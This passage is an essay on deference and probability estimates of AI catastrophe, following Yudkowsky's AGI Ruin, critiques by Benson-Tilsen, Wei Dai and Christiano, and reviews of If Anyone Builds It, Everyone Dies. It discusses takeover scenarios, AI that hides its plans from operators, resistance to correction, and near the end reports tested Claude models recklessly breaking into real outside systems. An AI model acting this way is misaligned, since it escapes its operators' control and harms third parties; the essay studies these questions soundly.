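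He also says that nobody becomes a core alignment researcher by reading his list and agreeing with it, because such a researcher could have written it from scratch. He is certain that some of his analysis is mistaken, and says that finding the mistakes takes the same skill as writing the list. He had tried hard to replace himself before his health got worse, and he took it as a bad sign that he was still the one writing the list 21 years after he entered the field. He allowed that other people might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up, though he wasn't hopeful.

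Yudkowsky also complains about deference to people who are less worried than he is. Most organisations have no plan for surviving AGI, he says, and a pretend plan would fool effective altruists who are too "modest" to trust their own judgement about the gaps in it. Someone who spots a hole in a company's safety plan but assumes the company knows better ends up with a lower p(doom) than their own reasoning supports.

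Goldman asked only that a follower would have noticed if the argument were bad, whereas Yudkowsky asks that the follower could have come up with it unaided. By that standard, much of the agreement with *AGI Ruin* would count for little, since most people who agree with it learned the arguments from him. The standard may be sensible for choosing researchers, but it is too strict for deciding whose agreement counts as evidence. Most mathematicians who can check a difficult proof could not have found it, but their endorsement is still evidence that it is correct.

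### Against modesty

The word "modest" refers to a view that Yudkowsky attacked five years earlier in "Against Modest Epistemology" (2017), a chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*. Modest epistemology is his name for distrusting one's own reasoning because people who seem just as reasonable disagree. Its supporters often cite Aumann's theorem on disagreement. Yudkowsky replies that ideal reasoners agree because each follows the evidence as well as possible. He says people who move towards one another's opinions in order to agree are copying the result without doing the reasoning.

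He tries to state the modest rule precisely enough to test it. Suppose a woman believes she reasons better than most people. Under the rule, she should consider everyone who believes this about themselves, cranks included, and assume she is as fallible as they are on average. She can't count her training in probability in her favour, because a crank would also claim to be special.

Yudkowsky then applies the rule to sleep. People who are dreaming usually think they are awake. If dreamers make up a third of everyone who thinks they are awake, then under the rule each person should put the chance that they are awake at 67%, however clearly they can see the room. He considers this absurd, because someone who is awake has evidence that a dreamer lacks. He also asked a supporter of modesty why the man didn't believe in God, as most people do, and the man answered "Just no." Yudkowsky argues that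 anyone who allows himself that exception is already using his own judgement to decide when to trust his own judgement.

Commenters objected that hardly anyone holds such a general rule. Modest people usually defer on particular questions to a specific group, such as those who have studied the subject. That describes most deference about AI fairly well, but people still have to decide whether the relevant group is machine-learning researchers, safety researchers or MIRI, and those groups give very different answers.

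Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He describes a disagreement with Anna Salamon, who later ran CFAR, about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs. He wanted to write a careful script for local groups, and she wanted to find some volunteers and improvise. They spent a couple of months on the script, and it failed. Salamon had understood his reasons and still disagreed, so he concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was right. After that, he became reluctant to disagree with her. He treats Bostrom similarly, and occasionally reconsiders an idea of Bostrom's that he doesn't find useful, because Bostrom knows his doubts and still thinks the idea may matter.

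The story also gives readers a reason not to defer to Yudkowsky merely because of his standing. He points out that any outsider who judged by reputation would have trusted him over Salamon on how to teach rationality, and would have been wrong. He advises people to spend most of their time on the question itself and less on who is reliable. He also advises them to record how often particular people are right, and to defer more to someone who was right when they themselves disagreed. In a later chapter he recommends settling disagreements with bets, and mentions that a friend had won hundreds of dollars from him by betting on an AI benchmark. Few of his readers have tested their judgement of AI against his in this way, so by his own advice few have good reason to copy his p(doom).

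Yudkowsky's attack on modesty can keep estimates high even among people who don't defer to him. Suppose a reader works through *AGI Ruin* and puts the probability of catastrophe at 95% (odds of 19 to 1). If she gives equal weight to a typical machine-learning researcher's estimate of 5% (1 to 19) and averages the log odds, she ends at 50%. If she follows Yudkowsky and sees no special reason to trust the researcher, she stays at 95%. He probably adjusted his own published figure little in this way, which supports Ngo's suggestion that it may be closer to an independent impression than other people's figures are.

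One commenter asked whether Yudkowsky would test his approach in a forecasting tournament, since research on these tournaments had found that a careful average of many forecasts beats almost every individual. The same discussion produced a good reason for a group to want immodest members anyway. They may improve the group's forecast by looking harder for errors, even if each would do better personally by accepting the average. The commenter compared them to active traders, who make markets more efficient but lose money as a group. In Banerjee's queue, by contrast, people help themselves by copying others and harm everyone behind them.

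Gregory Lewis took the opposite side in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, which recommends moving towards the opinions of one's peers. Yet he too thinks it is usually most helpful for people to publish the estimate they reach from their own judgement, because others can then average the estimates without double counting.

### A follower's account

In *Dangers of deference* (September 2022), Benson-Tilsen accepts that deferring often makes sense but lists its dangers, including the double counting that feeds information cascades. He also warns that people who defer get an opinion without the reasons behind it, so they can't tell in detail what to do about it. Acting on it is discouraging because they can't fully see why the action is good. People who intend to defer anyway also have less reason to learn, so the group takes in less information.

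People may also copy beliefs that a leader doesn't hold. Followers often infer a leader's opinions from his behaviour, and he may be acting for the sake of appearances. If the head of an institute stays cheerful about a failing project to keep up morale, his admirers may conclude that it is going well and plan their own work around it. Benson-Tilsen adds that funders who rely on borrowed opinions make room for hype, fraud and grabs for power. All of these problems get worse if people choose whom to follow by how many others already do.

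One commenter suggested that researchers should defer to others about which questions are worth investigating but leave the answers open. Another thought that adopting other people's beliefs saves a lot of effort and probably makes people more accurate, as long as they follow mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. On AI risk, that advice would favour the machine-learning researchers' median of 5% over Yudkowsky's figure.

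In November 2025 Benson-Tilsen described his own case in *The problem of graceful deference*. Around 2016, when people asked why he worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, he answered that a better theory would show what kinds of agent are possible, and so how designers might set an AI's values. He wishes he had said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He still thinks the technical answer is true and useful, but anyone who heard it would have counted him as an independent judge of whether decision theory mattered.

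He thinks something similar happened to the whole field. It seems to him to have put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", by which he means convincing everyone not to build AGI. He calls this a founder effect of Yudkowsky's and blames it on many people relying on the same judgement, when they could have stayed open to approaches they doubted, couldn't evaluate or had no talent for.

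MIRI's history partly fits this account. In 2013 it decided to put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that people could just decide not to build AGI. He argued that restraint by the leading companies would only buy time until better chips and algorithms brought AGI within reach of weaker groups. The one exception he allowed was a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. The year after *AGI Ruin*, MIRI adopted a goal close to that exception, an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and ranked policy and communications above research.

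Other people had their own reasons for preferring research, though. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, another MIRI speaker says he came to favour technical work for somewhat different reasons from Yudkowsky's. He expected some strategic insights to come only from doing the research, and he thought nobody else would do it. Outside MIRI, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises Scott Alexander's reasons for disliking a slowdown. He feared that a campaign by safety advocates would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, so that reckless developers would reach advanced AI first. People can share that worry without trusting Yudkowsky. Deference may have made the neglect of persuasion more uniform, but Benson-Tilsen's memory is direct evidence only about himself.

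He sees the same problem in forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Most of the money and effort spent on reducing the risk presumes that AGI will come in less than a decade, and he considers this consensus somewhat overconfident and less real than it looks. If people said which forecasters they rely on, he could criticise those forecasters' arguments, but for now he says he is taking potshots at an "amorphous unaccountable ooze".

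### How to defer in the open

In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen offers about ten ways to defer with less damage, rather than asking people to stop. He admits that he uses them only a bit himself.

People first have to notice that they are deferring. He suggests checking whether they can recall the arguments for a belief, the arguments behind those arguments, and what would change their mind. Feeling nervous about saying the opposite is another sign of deference. Then they should say that they are deferring, much as Clarke asked people to do for timelines, and give the probability they held before adjusting it to other people's.

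They should also say whom they rely on and refer objectors to that person. In his example, someone who trusts Carol on a subject can tell a critic to debate Carol, and other people should accept that as a respectable answer. In return, the people whom others rely on should feel more obliged than anyone else to answer criticism or change their minds. People who defer should also say what would make them stop, such as visible errors in the expert's case or a history of plausible arguments that turned out wrong. By that rule, critics can fairly raise Garfinkel's list of failed forecasts with anyone who relies on Yudkowsky, even someone who can't follow the technical dispute.

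Benson-Tilsen describes the trusted person as a steward. Followers give the steward control over some of their judgements, but they stay responsible for those judgements, keep a record of how well he handles them, and can take back control.

He also wants speakers to separate what they have worked out themselves from what they have picked up from others. Instead of saying that alignment is hard, someone might say that every expert whose writing on AI makes sense to them thinks so, and that they haven't tried it themselves. The listener then knows that the speaker has judged only which writers make sense.

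One commenter worried that people would stop defending their positions, and thought it healthy for them to give their best arguments even if those arguments weren't what convinced them. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and suggested giving both the best arguments and the actual causes of the belief.

These habits depend on people recognising what they are doing, and his experience as a mentor was not encouraging. Newcomers to AI safety asked established researchers at workshops, including him, what was important and what to work on. Between about 2016 and 2019 he told dozens of them to stop trying so hard to defer, but he never found a way to make them see that they were copying a consensus.

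### Wei Dai's criticism

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who was arguing against MIRI's plans as early as 2004, objected when Benson-Tilsen called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject. Dai held Yudkowsky largely responsible for the deference, because Yudkowsky had written very confidently and had not explicitly pushed back when people relied on him too much. Garfinkel had credited Yudkowsky with frequent warnings against deference. The 2017 chapter and *AGI Ruin* support Garfinkel, but both came after MIRI had settled on technical research in 2013. Confident writing can also persuade people to defer even when its author asks them not to.

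Dai also listed several strategic errors. Yudkowsky had aimed to win by building a safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to race. He had thought a small team could win such a race while also doing the extra work of making its AI safe. He had expected faster progress on hard problems than anyone achieved, including on decision theory, which Dai says remains far from solved about 16 years later. Dai thinks Yudkowsky still focuses too much on AI takeover and neglects other ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

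Dai said these mistakes had seemed obvious at the time, and his old posts support this for at least some of them. In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* (2012), he doubted that Yudkowsky and his colleagues were much better than their critics at working out how to respond to advanced AI. "FAI" is short for Friendly AI, an older name for aligned AI. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), he thought the obvious lesson of people's past record on philosophical problems was that a future team would be very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to all the philosophical questions its AI would raise.

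He reopened the argument in 2025 with *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He expected MIRI's defenders to say that nobody could have known in 2013 how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth a try. One commenter had instead understood the pitch as a very bad plan that was still better than every alternative. Another, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, didn't remember a plan to build a world-altering AI as central. He remembered MIRI trying to make technical progress, create a wider research field and improve the thinking of key decision-makers. If he is right, MIRI did try to persuade people, though it aimed at a small audience.

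Benson-Tilsen answered that Dai might well be a very good strategist, but that Yudkowsky was probably still better after working on the problem for more than 20 years. He thought it fairer to compare Yudkowsky's influence with its absence than with an improved version of it. He said Yudkowsky's early essays had supplied much of the background that drew others into the field, and LessWrong had probably done more than anything else to make a social victory possible. Dai suggested that explaining the background and choosing a strategy are different skills, and that people had wrongly trusted Yudkowsky on the second because of the first. Benson-Tilsen considered skill at explaining the background strong evidence of skill at strategy. He also said that people can defer too much even to the best person available.

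Dai then asked why people hadn't formed their own judgements. He wondered whether the cause was youth, Yudkowsky's confident manner, or a salary from an institute that Yudkowsky had founded. Benson-Tilsen thought this was a good question but off his topic. He said that everyone has to defer on a great deal and can only choose which questions to investigate first, since each could take up a career. He added that being paid had made him feel more obliged not to defer. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had also been young and had started from scratch, while later researchers could build on his work.

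Dai's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. His doubts were on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's readers could find them, so a newcomer didn't need rare talent to learn that the plan had serious critics. Deciding whether the critics were right was harder, and Dai had written in 2012 that he couldn't trust any of them, including himself.

### Can the only competent judge ask people not to defer?

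*AGI Ruin* appears to contradict itself on deference. Yudkowsky asks for people who think without him, but he also says that funders can't tell good alignment work from bad without his supervision, and that every candidate plan fails as soon as he points out its flaws. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that someone who presents himself as the only responsible adult is telling people that he is cleverer than they are and that they should defer to him.

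That reading has some logic behind it. A funder who believes what Yudkowsky says about funders can't rely on her own assessment of a research proposal, and she can't rely on other experts, since he thinks almost none of them can judge it either, so she can only ask him or give up. But if she can't tell good alignment work from bad, she has no good way of checking that he is the exception, so she is already deferring to him when she accepts his claim.

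Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's argument requires the opposite of deference. If everyone relies on him, he becomes the bottleneck, and by his own account humanity then dies. He knows that his analysis contains errors, and people who merely trust him won't find them. On this reading, he complains that nobody else can do the work because he wants colleagues, and people don't become colleagues by trusting him.

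Both commenters have a point, because Yudkowsky's words affect different readers differently. A young researcher can respond by trying to find a flaw in the list. A funder who must decide this month, or a member of the public wondering how worried to be, doesn't have time to become his peer. For them, the claim that almost nobody else can judge the matter works as a reason to trust him, whatever he intended.

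The strength of that reason depends on whether the claim is true. The top-rated comment on *AGI Ruin* said that many other people could have written such a list. Yudkowsky responded with *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, which invited readers to write their own account of corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. He said he didn't really believe in such tests, and admitted that he would fail many that other people designed around things they found easy. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* says the challenge drew a lot of great comments, and expands one of them into a post. That is one reader's opinion, and the commenters had a prompt, which Yudkowsky says a true peer wouldn't need. But after he published his list, nobody could show that they would have written it without him.

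Yudkowsky had also named an exception. In the 2017 chapter he says he later discovered, from one of Bostrom's papers, that Bostrom had recognised the importance of AI alignment three years before he did. Recognising the problem is easier than listing 43 obstacles to solving it, but at least one person noticed the danger without Yudkowsky persuading him, which makes the harshest passages of *AGI Ruin* look exaggerated.

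### Research agendas and probabilities

These complaints are mostly about what people work on. Benson-Tilsen's main examples are decision theory, the neglect of persuasion, and timelines. Yudkowsky complains that people can't do original research or see through bad plans. Neither says that community members copied a p(doom) of 95%. Yudkowsky thinks that figure is about right, so he would have less reason to complain if they had.

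Benson-Tilsen's admission makes it more plausible that people also took their high estimates of catastrophe from others, since someone who takes a research programme from Yudkowsky has probably also absorbed some of his reasons for thinking it urgent. But it is easier to adopt someone's research topic than their probability of catastrophe. A student has to work on something, and may reasonably pick a respected thinker's problem while remaining unsure how likely catastrophe is.

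Pessimists can also ask for action without asking anyone to share their confidence. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a discussion of why MIRI is so sure that alignment is difficult, a LessWrong writer drafted a paragraph that Yudkowsky and Soares could have put in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, they would admit that their confidence looks strange, explain that it rests partly on technical intuitions from their own research, and accept that readers may reasonably not share it. They would then argue that readers don't need that much confidence to conclude that building superintelligence now is reckless. This is close to Benson-Tilsen's advice to argue from a weaker claim that one can defend without deferring. A reader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% could accept the conclusion for her own reasons, without being counted as further support for a 95% estimate.

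## If high estimates did spread by deference, are they wrong?

Someone who argues that p(doom) must be low because people copied their estimates from Yudkowsky commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim only by where it came from. Suppose a man refuses to cross a bridge because a fortune-teller told him it would collapse. When he learns that she says this about every bridge, he loses his reason to worry, but he would make the same mistake if he concluded that the bridge must be sound.

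If an engineer inspects the bridge and finds the steel in good condition, the man has evidence that his belief was false. From the news about the fortune-teller, he learns only that the belief had less support than he thought. Philosophers say the engineer's report rebuts the belief and the news about the fortune-teller undercuts it. The charge of deference can only undercut high estimates, because it concerns the people who hold them and not the AI systems.

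Undercutting can still change a belief a great deal. Without the prophecy, the man should go back to whatever he would otherwise have thought, and since very few bridges collapse in a given year, he should cross. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI catastrophe, so a sceptic who expects estimates to fall almost to zero once people stop deferring is assuming a low starting point, which needs its own argument. Refuting some of the 43 points in *AGI Ruin* would not supply that argument, since people often defend true claims badly.

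### Correcting in both directions

Suppose two readers each work through the arguments and put p(doom) at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. One then spends a year among alarmed colleagues and moves to 70%, multiplying her odds by a little over nine. The other spends the year among sceptics and moves to 2%, dividing his odds by about twelve.

Both readers then discover that everyone around them took their view from one person, whose judgement justifies changing the odds by a factor of two. She should have doubled her odds once, to 1 to 2 (33%), and he should have halved his once, to 1 to 8 (11%). Their estimates were 68 percentage points apart and are now 22 apart. If that person's judgement had been worthless, both would have returned to 20%, and if it had justified a factor of four, they would be at 50% and about 6%. None of these corrections takes either estimate near zero.

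The calculation assumes the 20% estimate. A reader who formed that estimate from Yudkowsky's essays alone may have weighed every reason herself but seen only a one-sided selection of them, as Sempere warned.

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (August 2026), Liam Robins described correcting his own estimate. A year earlier, he had estimated probabilities for eleven claims that would each rule out catastrophe and combined them into an independent impression of 37.5%. That seemed far too high to him, so he cut it to 3.38%, partly because superforecasters gave very low figures and partly because AI developers and government officials, who knew the most, were not raising the alarm.

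He now thinks he was wrong to treat the insiders' silence as reassuring. Some may have missed the danger, and others may have seen it but carried on because they thought the benefits were worth the risk or felt trapped in a race. If they would have kept quiet whether or not the danger was real, their silence was not evidence either way. This is Goldman's point about the guru's blind followers, applied to people who weren't worried.

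Robins still gives superforecasters 60% of the weight. In a 2026 survey, their median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. The weighted average of that and his own updated figure of 42.22% is 17.42%. He admits that the weight is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale, which would have given about 5%. His estimate has risen since 2025 mostly because he defers less, and only a little because of new evidence about AI.

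### Christiano's list

Arithmetic of this kind can remove borrowed confidence, but it can't show whether the arguments are good. That requires people who understand the arguments to look for mistakes in them. Two weeks after Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, Christiano listed 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*.

The agreements would alarm most readers. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly take control from humanity, and that this could happen in an abrupt coup with little opportunity to resist. He also accepts that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time.

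Christiano's first disagreement is with Yudkowsky's central argument. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from experiments before then. Researchers can build small models of the failures they fear, such as an AI that behaves well to deceive its makers, and study them while the systems are still weak. He thinks institutions face a much harder problem because early failures won't force them to find a solution before pushing ahead, but that this doesn't make the scientific problem so much harder.

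He also argues that AI systems will probably be able to speed up alignment research a great deal before they can double the pace of AI research. Faster progress would then bring the danger closer but also increase the safety work done before it arrives. He agrees with Yudkowsky that this doesn't eliminate the problem.

Another disagreement is about what past failure shows. Yudkowsky is confident that alignment is very hard largely because of his experience working on it. Christiano replies that society has put very little effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. If so, MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is weak evidence that no such formula exists. Christiano concludes that we mostly don't know how hard alignment is.

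He stated most of these disagreements without arguing for them, so the list is more an expert's opinion than a refutation. It is still good evidence that he didn't simply trust Yudkowsky. He saw no "particular reason to defer to Eliezer at all" on what a workable plan would look like. He also pointed out that an earlier report by his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, described at least ten technical difficulties as serious as Yudkowsky's, about half of which Yudkowsky also listed. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that nobody else could have written such a document.

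Others then checked Christiano's claims. One commenter would have agreed with almost all of them without knowing who made them, but objected to his suggestion that AI would make human alignment researchers obsolete before it understood the world better than people do. Christiano conceded the point. Another researcher had privately listed disagreements with *AGI Ruin* when it appeared, and found eleven of them on Christiano's list too. The two lists are probably as close to independent judgements as this debate offers, though both writers knew the same literature and could have taken the same mistakes from it.

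Yudkowsky asked why the researcher had kept the list private, and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him in public until Christiano did. If so, the community had looked more united behind the pessimists than it was, because some people who had found faults in their case kept quiet.

Christiano didn't settle the matter either. In the discussion around *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, one writer argued that gradual, predictable progress could still end in a jump to superintelligence. On this view, it would be hard to stop at an AI that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more capable than people. Christiano's hope that AI will help with alignment depends on having enough time at that stage.

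### The same arguments four years later

*Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, written by someone who is not an alignment researcher, compares both documents with later events. It still agrees with most of Yudkowsky's points but judges that Christiano's predictions have held up better. Christiano had expected companies to train AI on many small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects alongside people, which is roughly how coding agents developed. Yudkowsky had tied many of his warnings to "sufficiently powerful" systems without specifying how powerful, so the writer often couldn't tell whether current models were evidence against him.

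Corrigibility is an example. Today's agents usually accept new instructions halfway through a task, which someone who had read only the warnings might not have expected. A commenter replied that these systems aren't yet coherent enough to test the claim, and that resistance should appear as they become more capable. After other objections, the author agreed to remove a section that attacked a weak version of one of Yudkowsky's arguments.

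Another commenter thought the gap between Yudkowsky and Christiano was small. Christiano had lost their bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, and had recently put the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40%. By his definition, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The commenter also thought the people around Yudkowsky who had predicted well were "basically just Paul". Someone else objected that they had agreed with Christiano's predictions at the time, after reading his reasons, though they couldn't have come up with all of them. They had also spent a lot of time on MIRI's writing, and said that deferring to it would have led them to bad predictions.

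So the moderates need the same correction as the pessimists, since some of their agreement may come from trust in Christiano.

### The conversations of 2021

Ngo had tested the pessimists' case before either list existed, in a series of long written discussions with Yudkowsky in September 2021, which MIRI published. Yudkowsky opened by calling alignment "really actually quite extremely difficult". *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* begins with the observation that AI had met several grand challenges, such as chess, with far less general ability than people had thought necessary. If that pattern continues, AI could do a lot of valuable work, including safety research, before it is general enough to take over.

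In their second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself better at improving itself. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had misjudged it in his early writing and was making a related mistake about consequentialism, here meaning the tendency of a capable system to choose whatever actions lead to the outcome it prefers.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, tried to identify the main point in dispute. In the follow-up discussion with Bensinger and Yudkowsky, he described Yudkowsky as believing in a "pit of generality", where an AI that gets close enough to the edge falls in and then improves until it is catastrophically powerful. Yudkowsky answered that he was very confident of this for an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the ablest mathematicians of the twentieth century, but less sure how far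 below that level the edge might be. He also acknowledged that deep learning had scaled up much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson.

According to that reply, near-certainty of catastrophe requires more than what Yudkowsky is sure of. Someone can accept that a system far cleverer than von Neumann would run away without knowing how much useful work weaker systems will do first, and the moderates' hopes depend on that work.

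The later conversations were with other people on similar topics. The last, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), discussed why an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations more readily than its good behaviour. MIRI then invited questions from readers.

In a comment under Christiano's list, Ngo wrote that he found Yudkowsky's intuitions interesting and valuable, but that Yudkowsky's reasoning couldn't justify his level of confidence. Yudkowsky had often said how hard it was to explain his ideas, and Ngo thought someone who understood them well enough to be so sure would have found it easier. Ngo allowed that some earlier critics had been very bad at understanding the arguments. His rejection of Yudkowsky's near-certainty is significant because he had studied the case closely and thought Yudkowsky deserved more deference than most people.

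### Reviews of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought the case to new informed readers. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research and once worked with both men, reviewed it in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He thought the book's first two parts were the best explanation of the basic danger for a general audience. He was also sympathetic to a narrower version of the title's claim, that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's.

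Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise to get from there to the full title, because superintelligence may arrive in a very different world, where AI that is strong but weaker than superintelligence has been available for some time and researchers have had much more practice at controlling it. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that these differences won't save anyone, but they hardly discuss them in the book. Shlegeris disagrees and thinks the years before superintelligence will offer many chances to reduce the risk. He says he made a version of their argument about five years earlier, before he began to change his mind about the speed of takeoff. He now thinks it is "pretty unclear" whether humanity will survive.

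Collier's *More Was Possible* identifies the same gap. She is a rationalist who worries about superintelligent AI, and she thinks that certainty of doom makes sense only if there is a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the idea in two sentences of their introduction and don't defend it. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on it, but she doesn't accept that. She also complained that his conclusion is the same now, when companies train AI on data, as it was in 2006, when he expected programmers to write it by hand.

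The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agreed with about half of the book's case and had argued with Yudkowsky about the rest for years. The reviewer accepted that people couldn't contain a superintelligence with goals of its own, but found two other premises barely defended: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions well without giving it long-term goals, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer finished the book still unsure whether people can shape what an AI wants, but thought it reckless of companies to try to build superintelligence.

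Some readers further from the field were less convinced. Understanding AI's reviewer, in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, was unpersuaded but struck by how many people in the industry believe AI could threaten humanity's existence. Jakub Kraus, writing for Lawfare, considered it an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what would happen before anyone built superhuman AI.

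The philosopher William MacAskill also criticised the book, and Bensinger answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill responded that the risk of an AI takeover is "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)". He favours working on many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow AI down. Bensinger thought their agreement on the need for government involvement mattered far more than whether the risk was 20 to 50% or much worse. Shlegeris replied that critics could reasonably respond to the much stronger claim because Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to put it at the centre of their book.

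Most of these critics are themselves worried, and several belong to the same social circles, so their agreement about the missing step is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Their agreement that the danger is real may also be partly due to Yudkowsky's influence, since Collier thinks most people in the field probably chose it because of him in some way. But the critics reject his near-certainty, which people who defer to him would not do, so that part of their judgement must have another source.

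### Evidence open to everyone

A reader in 2026 can learn much about AI misbehaviour without trusting any founder, because the companies publish their own reports of it. In a September assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

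Readers of such reports still depend on the companies to describe events honestly. But a company has little to gain from admitting that its product broke into somebody else's computers, and anyone can compare what the testers told the model with what it did.

These incidents are strong evidence that AI systems don't simply do as people tell them, but much weaker evidence about extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To judge whether reckless hacking could lead to human extinction, we have to predict how systems much more capable than today's will behave, and how well people will have learned to control them by then. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about those questions.

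How far an incident should move someone's estimate depends on how much it surprises them. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected AI to misbehave before it became overwhelmingly powerful. If a reader at 20% thought incidents like these were 90% likely if catastrophe is coming and 80% likely if it isn't, she should move only to about 22%. A sceptic at 2% who agreed with the first figure but put the second at only 30% should triple his odds, which takes him to about 6%.

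The same events can push one person's estimate in both directions. Robins took them as weak evidence that greater intelligence doesn't make AI more moral, which raised his estimate. But they also persuaded him that dangers will emerge gradually and that companies and governments will respond, which lowered it. He now gives people a 30% chance of spotting a misaligned AGI and stopping it from taking over.

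Better behaviour would be hard to interpret too. In the 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky thought that an AI would probably plot openly for a while before learning to hide its plans, and that its operators would then congratulate themselves on fixing the problem. Moderates would expect the same fall in visible misbehaviour if training had worked. Counting incidents can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to know what a model does when it is confident that nobody is watching.
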